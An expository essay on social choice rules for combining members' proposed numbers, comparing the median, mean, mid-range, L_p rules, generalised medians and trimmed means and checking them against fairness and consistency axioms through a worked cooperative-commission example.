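# Combining members' preferred values: generalised medians, the mean and L_p rules

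## What is a group choosing when it combines its members' preferred values?

Groups often have to choose a number, such as a tax rate, a membership fee or the price of a new product. One way is to ask each member for their preferred value and then apply a rule, agreed in advance, that combines the answers into one value. Such rules are part of social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences become collective decisions. The most familiar are the median, which is the middle answer, and the mean, which is the arithmetic average. Both belong to larger families of rules, and different rules can produce quite different outcomes from the same answers.

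### The setting

Each of n members proposes one value from a scale of allowed values, and member i's proposal is written vᵢ. *Aggregation over Metric Spaces* (Bulteau, Shahaf and colleagues, 2018) treats each proposal as both a vote and a candidate for the outcome. Members are therefore equal as proposers as well as voters, and nobody has to draw up a list of options beforehand.

A rule is a function f that assigns to every possible list of proposals one outcome, f(v₁, …, vₙ), on the same scale. It must cover every list because a group normally has to choose its rule before it knows the proposals, so an outcome that looks sensible for one list is weak evidence for the rule. Dietrich and List (2026) define rules the same way in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, and their examples include dictatorship, where the same member's value always prevails.

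Suppose a cooperative of five freelancers must set its commission, the share it keeps of each client's payment. The rate can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent and is currently 30. The members propose 10, 12, 14, 24 and 40 percent. The median of these is 14, the mean is 20, and the mid-range, halfway between the lowest and highest proposals, is 25. On a payment of 1,000 euros, the cooperative would keep 140 euros under the median, 200 under the mean and 250 under the mid-range. (The example adapts one from Shapiro and Talmon's *Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces* (2026), with different numbers.)

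### What a proposal reveals about preferences

A proposal shows which value a member likes best, but not how that member ranks the others. Without some assumption about that ranking, we can say little about whether an outcome is good or bad for the group.

The usual assumption is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a member likes an outcome less the further it is from their favourite value, or peak, on either side. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20 percent. It would be surprising if that politician ranked 70 percent second and 40 percent third.

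Single-peakedness does not determine how a member compares two values on opposite sides of the peak. Bulteau and colleagues, like Shapiro and Talmon, make a stronger assumption: member i prefers x to y exactly when x is nearer, that is, when |x − vᵢ| < |y − vᵢ|. Under this distance-based assumption, the member who proposed 24 must prefer 30 to 14, since 30 is six points away and 14 is ten. A member with the same peak whose preferences are only single-peaked might prefer 14, perhaps because a high commission drives clients away while a low one only means a tighter budget. An argument for a rule is safer if it needs only single-peakedness.

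Even the weaker assumption can fail. Suppose one member thinks the cooperative should either run a proper office on 40 percent or do next to nothing on 10, and considers 20 the worst choice because it costs money and pays for too little. This member ranks the rates 40, 10, 20. Suppose a second member ranks them 10, 20, 40 and a third ranks them 20, 40, 10. Two of the three then prefer 10 to 20, two prefer 20 to 40, and two prefer 40 to 10, so whichever of these rates the group adopts, a majority wants to replace it with another. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785.

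### Black's median voter theorem

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that such cycles cannot occur if all members have single-peaked preferences over one scale. In that case, no other value can beat the median proposal in a majority vote between the two.

When an odd number of members are ordered by their peaks, a majority prefers the middle peak, m, to any other value. The middle member and everyone above have peaks at m or higher, so they all prefer m to any lower value, and together they form a majority. Likewise, the middle member and everyone below form a majority that prefers m to any higher value. In the cooperative, the members at 14, 24 and 40 would vote for 14 against any lower rate, and the members at 10, 12 and 14 would vote for it against any higher one.

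A group with an even number of members has two middle peaks. Elkind and colleagues show that every value between them, inclusive, is unbeaten, though it may tie. If a sixth freelancer joined the cooperative and proposed 30, the unbeaten rates would run from 14 to 24. The group would need a convention for choosing one, such as always taking the lower middle proposal.

The proof doesn't use the distances between values, so it does not matter whether the member at 40 finds a rate of 14 mildly annoying or ruinous. This is the strength of the result, but also the main reason to doubt that it settles anything about fairness. The result also depends on how the group votes. Aldrich (2023), in *Duncan Black*, lists an open agenda among its assumptions, meaning that anyone may propose any alternative at any time and the group votes on alternatives in pairs. If a chair allowed a vote only between 24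 and 40, then 24 would win by four to one and nobody would get to vote on 14. Collecting the proposals and taking the median avoids that problem because it gives the value that an open series of votes would have reached.

A weaker majority argument also supports the mean. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which the mean voter's favourite outcome is unbeatable when a challenger needs 64 percent of the votes. Unlike Black's result, theirs extends to choices with more than one dimension. In the cooperative, at most three of the five members, or 60 percent, would support any given alternative to a rate of 20, so the mean would survive. It can lose when the conditions don't hold. Had the proposals been 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60, the mean would again be 20, but four of the five members would vote to replace it with 10.

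### Where the subject comes from

The statistician Francis Galton defended the middle value before Black did, in two short pieces in *Nature* in 1907, one on committees that fix sums of money and one on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. Black's theorem appeared shortly before Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions if members may hold any preferences. Aldrich explains that the two results are compatible because Black restricts the preferences members may have. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that without such a restriction practically every voting rule rewards some misreporting, and in 1980 Hervé Moulin described the rules that avoid this when preferences are single-peaked. Computer scientists began working on the subject in 1989, at first because the winners under some voting rules turned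 out to be very hard to compute. Bulteau and colleagues work in the resulting field, computational social choice, and apply one framework to rates, budgets, committees and legal texts.

In a late retrospective, *Arrow's Work and the Normative Theory of Committees* (1991), Black proposed that the best procedure selects the option that stands highest "on average" in the members' preferences. He added that because there is more than one concept of average, there is more than one acceptable procedure. Which concept suits a group depends on what the group is trying to do.

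### Three purposes

A group may be looking for a compromise between interests. The five freelancers want different rates but must all live with one, so they have to decide how to spread the disappointment. The median, 14, is 26 points from the highest proposal, 40. The mid-range, 25, is within 15 points of every proposal, and no other rate makes the largest distance that small, but the three members who wanted 14 or less are all worse off than they would be at 20. The mean lies between the median and the mid-range here, and it gives large distances more weight than the median does and less than the mid-range does. These comparisons all assume that a point of distance is the same loss for every member, and the proposals give no evidence of whether that is true.

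The mean also depends on the scale. Dietrich and List observe that averaging has a stable meaning only if the admissible scales differ only in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The cooperative's commission does not meet this condition, because it could be expressed as a share of what the client pays or as a mark-up on what the freelancer receives, and a commission of 10 percent is a mark-up of 11.1 percent. If the members average their proposals as mark-ups and convert the result back, they get a commission of 21.8 percent instead of 20. The median is 14 percent either way, because it depends only on the order of the proposals.

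A second purpose is to give each member an equal say, which matters more here than how far each ends up from the outcome. Galton thought this called for the median. According to Karl Pearson's biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, his examples were a jury assessing damages and a council deciding on a sum of money, where every voter ought to have the same authority. A majority will find any value except the middle one too high or too low. The average, in Galton's words, "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in Pearson's chapter *Statistical Investigations*). If the member at 40 had written 90, the mean would have risen from 20 to 30, but the median would have stayed at 14.

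This is a good argument against the mean where members can ask for anything they like, but it seems incomplete as an account of equal influence. In a group of five, any member who raises their proposal by ten points raises the mean by two, so by that measure the members have equal influence. If three members propose 0 and two propose 100, the median is 0, as it would be if the two had stayed away. The mean is 40, two fifths of the way from 0 to 100, which matches the two members' share of the group. Galton's principle gives each member an equal vote but lets the majority decide the whole result, and a group might instead want each member to have an equal share in it.

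Bulteau and colleagues link the choice to the parameter p of the L_p rules, a family that includes the median (p = 1), the mean (p = 2) and the mid-range (p = ∞). They interpret p as the relative influence of an individual and suggest that the mid-range protects minorities because it does not disregard outliers. This is true of a minority at either end, but the members at 12, 14 and 24 could have submitted any values between 10 and 40 without changing the mid-range.

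The third purpose is to estimate a fact. Suppose the five members had been asked what commission would just cover the cooperative's costs next year. The same five numbers would then be estimates of a quantity that doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. The right rule would be the one that tends to come closest to that quantity, and fairness would matter little. The member who answered 40 may be the only one who has read the accounts, or may have misplaced a decimal point. How much weight an outlying number deserves depends on which of these is more common. Bulteau and colleagues distinguish objective social choice, which tries to recover a ground truth, from subjective social choice, which combines opinions, and place their own work in the second group.

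In *Vox Populi* (1907), Galton conflated choosing an estimate that represents a group with choosing one that is likely to be accurate. The group was estimating the weight of an ox, so he could check the answer against the true weight. Yet he gave a democratic reason for using the median: a majority of the voters condemned every other estimate as too low or too high. That is a reason to regard the median as the voice of the people, but it does not show that the median is likely to be accurate.

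### Two ambiguous names

Authors use "generalised median" for two things. In the literature that follows Moulin, it is the median of the members' proposals and some fixed extra values, known as phantoms. With four phantoms at 18 added to the cooperative's five proposals, the median of the nine numbers is 18. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) calls this the "phantom median voter". Shapiro and Talmon use the term for a score that compares a new value with the status quo, the value that stays in force unless enough members support a change. A member's gain is how much closer the new value is to their peak than the status quo is, and the score is the k-th largest gain, where k is the number of supporters required. If the cooperative needs four supporters out of five to change its rate of 30, the proposal with the highest score is 24. Below, "generalised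 median" means Moulin's family, and Shapiro and Talmon's score is called the supermajority order statistic.

"Mean" is the more misleading of the two words, since both of its senses are natural. It usually refers to the average of the proposals, which is 20 in the cooperative, and it has that sense below. Shapiro and Talmon also discuss a "mean" rule, but theirs looks for the value that gives members the highest average gain. A rate of 14 brings an average gain of 5.6 points over the current 30, and a rate of 20 brings only 4.4. No rate does better than 14. Each member's distance from the status quo is fixed, so the average gain is highest where the total distance to the proposals is smallest, and with an odd number of members that is at the median. Shapiro and Talmon recommend their mean to communities that want to maximise the sum of members' gains. A cooperative that took this as advice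 to average its proposals would set a commission of 20 percent, whereas the rule they describe, with a simple majority requirement, leads to 14.

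## How do the median, the mean and the other L_p rules turn proposals into one value?

We can find the median by sorting the proposals and taking the middle one, and the mean by adding them up and dividing by the number of proposals. Both rules choose the value that minimises a total based on the members' distances from the outcome, but they differ in how heavily they count long distances.

For any number p from 1 upwards, Bulteau and colleagues define the L_p rule as the one that chooses the allowed value x with the smallest total

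|x − v₁|^p + |x − v₂|^p + … + |x − vₙ|^p.

For p = ∞ the rule minimises the largest single distance. When p is 1, a distance of 20 points costs twice as much as a distance of 10. When p is 2 it costs four times as much, and when p is 3, eight times. The five freelancers who proposed commissions of 10, 12, 14, 24 and 40 percent would get these outcomes:

| p | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
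| Commission (percent) | 14 | 17.9 | 20 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 24.8 | 25 |

The commission rises with p because one proposal lies far above the others. With other lists, the result need not rise with p. If the proposals were 0, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the median and the mid-range would both be 5 and the mean would be 5.6.

### How members pull on the outcome

If x moves up slightly, it gets closer to the members above it and further from those below. A cost of d^p changes with the distance d at a rate of p·d^(p−1). At the minimum the gains and losses cancel, so the sum of (x − vᵢ)^(p−1) over the members below x equals the sum of (vᵢ − x)^(p−1) over the members above it. NIST's *LP LOCATION*, a manual page for the US standards agency's statistical software, gives the same condition in one equation.

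The outcome behaves as if each member pulled it towards their own proposal with a force equal to their distance from it raised to the power p − 1, and it settles where the pulls balance. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) describe the median this way in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*. For the median, p = 1, so the exponent is zero and every member pulls with a force of 1 from any distance, a principle they call "one voter, one vote with a unit force". A member whose proposal is the outcome can resist with any force up to 1, in either direction. At 14 percent, two freelancers pull down and two pull up, so the outcome stays there. At 12 percent, three pull up and one pulls down, and the member at 12 can cancel only one of the two extra upward pulls, so the outcome moves up.

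For p = 2, the force equals the distance. The condition becomes (v₁ − x) + … + (vₙ − x) = 0, and solving for x gives the mean. At the mean of 20 percent, the downward pulls are 10, 8 and 6 and the upward pulls are 4 and 20, so both sides total 24.

For p = 3 the force is the square of the distance. The freelancers' outcome lies between 14 and 24, so it solves

(x − 10)² + (x − 12)² + (x − 14)² = (24 − x)² + (40 − x)².

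This simplifies to x² + 56x = 1,736, whose positive solution is about 22.2. The member at 40 now supplies 99 percent of the upward pull, compared with 83 percent under the mean and 50 percent under the median.

As p grows, the furthest member on each side outweighs any fixed number of nearer ones. If one member is even slightly further away than another, the ratio of their distances exceeds 1, so a large enough power makes it arbitrarily large. The pulls can then balance only if the lowest and highest proposals are almost equally far from the outcome, so the outcome approaches the mid-range.

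Statisticians worked out these rules long before social choice theorists took them up. *Extended Order-p Means and Modes of Continuous Densities* (Welk, 2026) traces the history. Gauss noted in 1809 that other even powers could replace the square, and that the mid-range was the limit as the power grows. Glaisher proved in 1872 that p = 1 gives the median. The family also continues below 1, and as p approaches 0 the outcome approaches the most frequent proposal, provided there is a single most frequent one. For the proposals 10, 10, 24, 25 and 40, that would be 10, although the median is 24. Bulteau and colleagues stop at p = 1. Below it, a member's pull weakens with distance and the sum that the rule minimises can have several local minima, so a point where the pulls balance may not be the outcome.

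### Ties, gaps and computation

If the scale has no gaps, every finite p above 1 gives exactly one outcome. Jackson (1923) proved this in *Note on Quartiles and Allied Measures*. The slope of the total being minimised keeps increasing as x increases, so it can be zero only once. The mid-range is also unique on such a scale.

This also makes the outcome easy to compute. A group can start with the interval from the lowest proposal to the highest, check which way the members pull at its midpoint, keep the half in that direction, then repeat. For the freelancers, seven steps narrow the answer to within a quarter of a point. Bulteau and colleagues suggest gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the outcome a little in the direction that lowers the total. The median, the mean and the mid-range can be calculated directly, without a search.

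If the scale has gaps, the group can compute the outcome as if there were none and then compare the nearest allowed values on either side. Suppose the cooperative allows only multiples of five. With p = 3, the candidates are 20 and 25. The sum of cubed distances to the proposals is 9,792 for 20 and 10,279 for 25, so the commission is 20. The group should compare these sums instead of rounding, because the sum generally rises at different rates on either side of its minimum unless p is 2. Gaps can also produce ties. If only multiples of ten were allowed, 20 and 30 would tie under the mid-range rule, since each is 20 points from the furthest proposal.

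The median can also be tied when the number of members is even. If the member at 14 left, the proposals would be 10, 12, 24 and 40, and every rate from 12 to 24 would give the same total distance of 42. One option is always to take the lower middle proposal. Dietrich and List also mention accepting the whole interval as the answer, or choosing between the two middle proposals at random. Bulteau and colleagues use a "reduced" rule, which takes the limit of the L_p outcomes as p falls towards 1.

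Jackson showed how to find that limit. When p is close to 1, a pull of d^(p−1) is approximately 1 + (p − 1) log d. Equal numbers of members pull each way, so the ones cancel and the logarithms must balance. This means that the product of the distances to the proposals below x must equal the product of the distances to those above:

(x − 10)(x − 12) = (24 − x)(40 − x).

The solution is 20, whereas the usual midpoint convention gives 18. Tsang and Pereira also found that the limit differs from the midpoint. They constructed a second family of distance measures that approaches the p = 1 case but leads to a different limit, so the definition of the median alone does not determine the value 20.

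The limit also has a practical drawback, because outlying proposals can change it. If the member at 40 had written 90, the limit would have moved from 20 to 22.2, while the midpoint would have stayed at 18. A group that chose the median to avoid the influence of outlying proposals would restore some of it by breaking ties this way, although the result would still lie between the two middle proposals. Jackson described the approach as "of theoretical rather than practical interest", which seems right.

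### One dissenter and one swing voter

The effect of p on an individual's influence is easiest to see when members make only two different proposals. Suppose k of n members propose 1 and the rest propose 0. At an outcome x, the n − k members at 0 each pull down with force x^(p−1), and the k members at 1 each pull up with force (1 − x)^(p−1). Setting the totals equal gives

x = 1 / (1 + ((n − k)/k)^(1/(p−1))).

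For p = 2, x is k/n, the fraction of members who proposed 1. As p grows, x approaches one half whatever the sizes of the two groups. As p falls towards 1, x approaches whichever value has the majority.

Two examples use a group of 101 members. In the first, 100 members propose 0 and one proposes 1. In the second, 50 propose −1 and 51 propose 1, so one member switching sides would reverse the majority. Rescaling the formula from the interval [0, 1] to [−1, 1] gives an outcome of (1 − r)/(1 + r) in the second example, where r = (50/51)^(1/(p−1)).

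| p | Lone dissenter at 1, others at 0 | 51 members at 1, 50 at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0198 |
| 2 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 3 | 0.0909 | 0.0050 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the median, the dissenter has no effect, but in the divided group, one member who switches from 1 to −1 moves the outcome from one end of the scale to the other. Under the mid-range rule, the dissenter moves the outcome halfway to 1 against the wishes of 100 others, and the member who switches has no effect.

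Bulteau and colleagues plot the same two cases, but their printed formulas contain an error in both the preprint and the journal version. They have n where the derivation gives n − 1, and n/(n + 2) where it gives (n − 1)/(n + 1). With 101 members, the printed formulas give 1/102 at p = 2, which contradicts the correct value of 1/n printed beside them. The error at this size is too small to affect the argument.

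The comparison complicates their interpretation of p as an individual's relative influence. Raising p gives the dissenter more influence and the swing voter less, so the interpretation fits only members with outlying proposals. The mean is the only L_p rule that treats the two members alike, because a one-point change in anyone's proposal has the same effect on the result.

For other finite values of p above 1, the effect of a small change in a proposal depends on the proposal's distance from the outcome. The effect grows with distance when p is above 2 and shrinks with distance when p is between 1 and 2. Each member has a weight of |vᵢ − x|^(p−2), where x is the current outcome. If a member raises their proposal slightly, the outcome rises by the increase times that member's share of the total weight. When p is 3, the weight equals the distance, so the freelancer at 40 has 35 percent of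 the influence and the one at 24 has less than 4 percent. When p is 1.5, the freelancer at 40 has 11 percent and the one at 14 has 27 percent.

Even with p slightly above 1, a distant proposal has some effect on the result. The result is therefore never exactly 0, although 100 members propose it, so these rules fail majoritarity, the requirement that a rule choose any value a majority proposes.

### Power means and L_p costs

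The power mean has a similar name and is easy to mistake for an L_p rule. A power mean of order p raises each proposal to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. For the freelancers, the power means of order 2 and 3 are 22.9 and 25.5, while the L_p rules for the same p give 20 and 22.2. As p grows, the power mean approaches the highest proposal, 40, while the L_p rule approaches the mid-range.

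Welk points out that adding a constant to every proposal adds the same constant to an L_p outcome, but not in general to a power mean. The cooperative's members could, for example, propose the share that the freelancer keeps instead of the commission. Their proposals would then be 90, 88, 86, 76 and 60 percent. The power mean of order 2 is 80.8, which leaves a commission of 19.2 percent instead of the 22.9 percent obtained from the commission proposals. An L_p rule gives the same commission either way, since the distances between the proposals have not changed. Welk also connects the two families by describing an L_p rule as choosing the value for which the power mean of the distances to the proposals is smallest.

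The other quantity is the L_p social cost, which computer scientists use to study where to put a public facility such as a library. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) defines it as the p-th root of the total that the L_p rule minimises. Taking the root does not change which outcome minimises it, and the result can be used to score the outcome of any rule. With p = 3, the freelancers' median scores 26.5, their mean 21.4 and the L_3 outcome 20.9.

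A paper about L_p costs may therefore evaluate a rule that is not an L_p rule for most values of p. For example, Chan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost*, evaluate a rule for points on a map that takes the median of each coordinate separately. They use the same rule for every p and change only the cost they judge it by. Such comparisons measure how much a group gives up when it picks a rule because it resists misreporting.

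### Trimmed means

L_p rules with p between 1 and 2 are one way to compromise between the median and the mean. A more familiar way is to discard the most extreme proposals and average the rest. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, treat these averages as a family of rules for groups with an odd number of members. Discarding nothing gives the mean, and discarding equal numbers from both ends until one proposal remains gives the median. Discarding only the highest and the lowest gives the Olympic mean, which figure skating has used to combine judges' scores. LIBOR, a former benchmark interest rate, was the average of the banks' submissions after the top and bottom quarters were discarded.

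The freelancers' Olympic mean is the average of 12, 14 and 24, or 16.7 percent. The Winsorized mean is similar, but it replaces each discarded proposal with the nearest remaining one. It averages 12, 12, 14, 24 and 24, which gives 17.2 percent.

*A knapsack for collective decision-making* (2024) describes the mean, the trimmed mean and the median as weighted averages of the sorted proposals. The mean gives every position the same weight, the median gives all the weight to the middle position, and a trimmed mean divides the weight equally among the positions left after trimming. The mid-range also fits this form, with half the weight on the lowest proposal and half on the highest. These weights depend on a proposal's rank, whereas the weights in an L_p rule generally depend on the proposal's distance from the outcome.

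The Olympic mean and the L_p rules respond differently when an outlying proposal becomes more extreme. If the member at 40 had written 90, the Olympic mean would have stayed at 16.7, because the rule discards the highest proposal whatever its value. The L_p outcome for p = 1.5 would have risen from 17.9 to 22.2, and on a scale with no upper limit that member could have raised it as far as they liked. Trimming protects against only as many extreme proposals at each end as it removes. If the members at 24 and 40 had both written 90, the rule would have discarded only one of those proposals, and the Olympic mean would have been 38.7 percent, while the median would still have been 14.

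## Which basic fairness and consistency requirements does each rule meet?

Social choice theorists compare rules by checking which ones satisfy certain axioms, which are properties a group might want. An axiom covers every possible list of proposals, so a single counterexample shows that a rule fails it. In this section, the number of members is odd and the scale has no gaps unless stated otherwise.

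### Requirements that nearly all the rules meet

Anonymity means that the outcome depends on the members' proposals, not on who makes them. In symbols, f(w₁, …, wₙ) = f(v₁, …, vₙ) whenever the list w is a reordering of the list v. The L_p rules, the order statistics (the k-th smallest proposal, for a fixed k) and the generalised medians satisfy anonymity, but dictatorship does not. A group can have good reasons to drop this axiom. For example, if the freelancers owned different numbers of shares in the cooperative, they might count each proposal once per share.

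Unanimity requires that f(c, …, c) = c. The L_p rules pass because choosing c makes every distance zero, but a generalised median can fail. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* restates the general form of Moulin's rule, in which the outcome is the median of n members' proposals and n + 1 phantoms. If every member proposes c, the median is c only when at least one phantom lies at or below c and at least one lies at or above it. The outcome can never fall below the lowest phantom or rise above the highest. If the lowest phantom were at 5 percent and all five freelancers proposed 3 percent, the commission would be 5 percent. A group can guarantee unanimity by putting one phantom at each end of the scale. Those two cancel out, leaving n − 1 phantoms to place freely.

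An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other value is better for some member and worse for nobody. For one number and single-peaked preferences, this is the same as lying between the lowest and highest proposals:

min(v₁, …, vₙ) ≤ f(v₁, …, vₙ) ≤ max(v₁, …, vₙ).

Moving up from a value inside this range hurts the member with the lowest proposal, and moving down hurts the member with the highest. If a value is outside the range, moving it to the nearest proposal helps everyone. Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Score*, call the condition range-respect and prove that it is equivalent to efficiency when a budget is split between two items, which is the same as choosing one number. All the rules meet it except generalised medians that fail unanimity. For the freelancers, every commission from 10 to 40 percent is efficient, so the axiom excludes absurd rules but doesn't help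 them choose between the median and the mean.

Authors use "monotonicity" for two different properties. One, response monotonicity, means that raising a proposal never lowers the outcome: if vᵢ ≤ vᵢ′, then f(…, vᵢ, …) ≤ f(…, vᵢ′, …). Every L_p rule satisfies it, because raising a proposal can only strengthen that member's upward pull or weaken their downward pull, so the point where the pulls balance cannot fall. The order statistics and the generalised medians satisfy it too. A rule that violated it would be hard to defend, since a member could lower the fee by asking for a higher one.

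Continuity requires that small changes in the proposals produce only small changes in the outcome. If a sequence of lists converges to v, the outcomes must converge to f(v). The rules here meet the stronger condition that if nobody changes their proposal by more than ε, the outcome changes by at most ε. For the L_p rules and order statistics, raising every proposal by ε raises the outcome by exactly ε, and by response monotonicity smaller increases cannot raise it further. The same bound holds for generalised medians, whose phantoms stay fixed.

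Choosing the most frequent proposal is not a continuous rule. With proposals of 10, 10, 24, 25 and 40, it selects 10, but if one of the two members at 10 writes 10.1 instead, no proposal is more frequent than the rest. Under a continuous rule, small differences such as rounding cannot abruptly change the result, but one member can still have a large effect by making a large change. In the group of 101 divided between −1 and 1, the swing voter can move the median from one end to the other, although the median moves gradually as the voter's proposal changes.

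### What happens when a member gives way

The other property, reinforcement monotonicity, requires that if f(v₁, …, vₙ) = x and one member changes their proposal to x, the outcome remains x.

The mean fails. In Dietrich and List's example, half the members of a group propose 10 and half propose 20, so the mean is 15. If one member moves from 10 to 15, the mean rises, to 15.5 in a group of ten.

The effect can build up. Suppose the freelancers announce the mean of 20 percent, and the member at 10 accepts it and changes their proposal to match. The mean rises to 22. The member at 12 then accepts 22, which raises the mean to 24, and the member at 14 accepts 24, which raises it to 26. The three members who wanted the lowest rates have all raised their proposals, and the commission is now higher than four of the five original proposals. The median would have stayed at 14 if any of them had changed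 their proposal to 14.

Every finite p above 1 produces the same problem. The members' pulls balance at the outcome, and a member who moves there stops pulling, so the outcome shifts away from that member's original proposal. The mid-range changes only if that member alone held the lowest or highest proposal. If the freelancer at 40 moved to the mid-range of 25, the mid-range would fall to 17.5, but the freelancer at 12 could move there without changing it. Order statistics meet the requirement because a member who moves to the outcome does not increase the number of proposals above or below it. Generalised medians meet it for the same reason.

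Failing this axiom is not obviously a fault. Under the mean, each proposal has a fixed weight, so a member who withdraws a request for a low rate should perhaps expect a higher one. Dietrich and List ask why a group should reject averaging on this ground alone, and answer that a rule which never rewards misreporting must satisfy the axiom. The axiom also matters in practice. A group that negotiates in rounds, announcing a provisional result each time, will find it hard to settle if the result changes whenever a member adopts it as their own proposal.

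### A conflict over L_1

Researchers disagree about whether minimising the sum of distances satisfies reinforcement monotonicity. Dietrich and List write that distance-based rules satisfy it if the distance is well-behaved. In both the preprint and the journal version of their paper, Bulteau and colleagues write that no L_p rule satisfies it when members propose whole budgets, not even L_1, and their proof for L_1 is the remark "consider a triangle".

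Dietrich and List are right. Let S(y) be the sum of the distances from y to the proposals, and let x minimise it. When member i moves from vᵢ to x, the new sum at any point y is

S′(y) = S(y) − d(y, vᵢ) + d(y, x).

Subtracting the new sum at x gives

S′(y) − S′(x) = [S(y) − S(x)] + [d(y, x) + d(x, vᵢ) − d(y, vᵢ)].

The first bracket cannot be negative because x minimised the old sum. The second cannot be negative because, by the triangle inequality, going from y to vᵢ through x is never shorter than going directly. So x still minimises the sum, and if it was the only minimiser before, it still is.

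A triangle is a borderline case, which may explain the mistake. Suppose three members each want to spend the whole budget on a different item. Their proposals form an equilateral triangle, and L_1 picks the centre, where each item gets a third of the budget. If one member moves to the centre, the other two pull on the outcome with unit forces at an angle of 120 degrees, which combine into a force of 1. A member at the outcome can offset a force of at most 1, so the outcome stays at the centre.

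The proof also shows why p has to be 1. Squared distance violates the triangle inequality. The squared distance from 10 to 20 is 100, but the squared distances from 10 to 15 and from 15 to 20 add up to only 25 + 25 = 50. The same failure occurs for every finite p above 1.

Bulteau and colleagues also say that the median of a single number fails when the number of members is even. Whether it fails depends on how the group handles ties. The rule passes if it returns every tied value, by the proof above, or if it returns the lower middle proposal, which is an order statistic. It fails if it returns the midpoint of the two middle proposals. For proposals of 10, 12, 24 and 40, the midpoint is 18, but if the member at 10 moves to 18, the midpoint becomes 21. Bulteau and colleagues' "reduced" rule also fails, because the same kind of concession moves its outcome from 20 to 22.5.

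### Majorities

Majoritarity requires that a value proposed by a majority of members wins. In their preprint, Bulteau and colleagues counted half of the members as a majority, but the journal version requires more than half. The change was necessary for rules with a single outcome, because if two members proposed 10 and two proposed 24, both values would otherwise have to win.

If a majority of members propose the same value, the median selects it. With an odd number of members, it is the only generalised median that always does. Taking the second-lowest of five proposals, for example, fails when two members propose 10 and three propose 24, because the outcome is 10. With an even number of members, the group can place one phantom anywhere to break ties, and a majority that agrees on a value still gets it. If four freelancers propose 10, 12, 24 and 40 and put the phantom at the current rate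 of 30, the outcome is 24, the value nearest to 30 in the tied range from 12 to 24.

The L_p rules with p above 1 fail majoritarity, as the lone dissenter example showed. Whether that is bad depends on whether the group wants a majority to decide the whole result. In an example from Suksompong and Teh's *Voting in Divisible Settings*, 50 people want a whole budget spent on one item and 49 want it spent on another. Minimising total distance gives the whole budget to the first item. A group that wants the second item to receive a share must choose a rule that fails majoritarity.

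### Treating high and low alike

A member who wants a high rate should perhaps have the same influence as one who wants a low rate. On a scale from 0 to 100, the axiom is

f(100 − v₁, …, 100 − vₙ) = 100 − f(v₁, …, vₙ).

All L_p rules meet this requirement, as the earlier switch from the commission to the freelancer's share illustrated. Order statistics other than the median do not. The second-lowest commission that the freelancers propose is 12 percent. If they instead proposed the share that the freelancer keeps, the second-lowest would be 76 percent, which means a commission of 24 percent. A group may want this asymmetry if it considers overcharging the more serious error, because under the second-lowest rule at most one freelancer in five can find the commission too high.

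Generalised medians give the same outcome when the scale is reversed only if their phantoms lie symmetrically around the middle of the scale. Four phantoms at 18 give the freelancers a commission of 18 percent. If they proposed the freelancer's share instead and left the phantoms at 18, the median would be a share of 60 percent, which means a commission of 40 percent. They would also have to move the phantoms to 82, because each phantom stands for a particular policy and an 18 percent commission is an 82 percent share.

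Dietrich and List use a related axiom, pairwise neutrality. If value a wins when a subgroup proposes a and everyone else proposes b, then b must win when the same subgroup proposes b and everyone else proposes a. The mean satisfies this axiom only because neither value ever wins outright in a divided group, which is little reason to favour it.

With an even number of members, no anonymous rule can satisfy reinforcement monotonicity and also treat high and low alike around every point of the scale. Suppose half of the members propose 10 and half propose 20. Reflecting the proposals around 15 gives the same list, so an anonymous rule that treats high and low alike must choose 15. If the members at 20 then move to 15 one after another, reinforcement monotonicity keeps the outcome at 15. But half of the members are now at 10 and half at 15, so symmetry requires 12.5. Choosing the lower middle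 proposal breaks the symmetry, and choosing the midpoint between the two middle proposals breaks reinforcement monotonicity. On a bounded scale, the group can instead put a tie-breaking phantom halfway between the ends, but the result then depends on where the scale ends.

### Changing the measuring scale

Independence of the scale comes in two strengths. The weaker version allows a new zero and a new unit, and requires f(av₁ + b, …, avₙ + b) = a·f(v₁, …, vₙ) + b for every positive a. The L_p rules and the order statistics satisfy it. The stronger version allows any increasing function φ and requires

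f(φ(v₁), …, φ(vₙ)) = φ(f(v₁, …, vₙ)).

If the freelancers apply each rule to the logarithms of their proposals and convert the result back, the mean falls from 20 percent to about 17.4 and the mid-range falls from 25 to 20, but the median is still 14.

Among efficient and anonymous rules, only order statistics can pass the stronger test. Suppose a rule picked a value that nobody had proposed. We could then stretch the scale so that this value moves but every proposal stays where it is. The outcome would have to stay the same because the proposals are unchanged, but the axiom requires it to move. The rule must therefore always pick one of the proposals. It must also pick the same rank each time, because an increasing function can turn any list of distinct proposals into any other, and continuity extends this to lists with ties. If the group also wants to treat high and low values alike, only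 the median remains.

An average is meaningful when the members agree on which differences are equal. Dietrich and List mention earthquake severity, which experts can express on a linear or a logarithmic scale, and grades such as A, B and C, which have an order but no distances. An annual fee in euros is better suited to averaging, because members can add and subtract euros, and quoting the fee per month or in dollars does not change the result. With a commission, somebody has to decide whether a step from 10 to 20 percent equals a step from 20 to 30, or from 20 to 40. If the group cannot agree, the mean will partly reflect the scale chosen by whoever wrote the form.

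However, a rule that meets the stronger version cannot use distances at all, because its result must stay consistent no matter how the scale is stretched. A group with a natural unit may reasonably consider that a waste of information.

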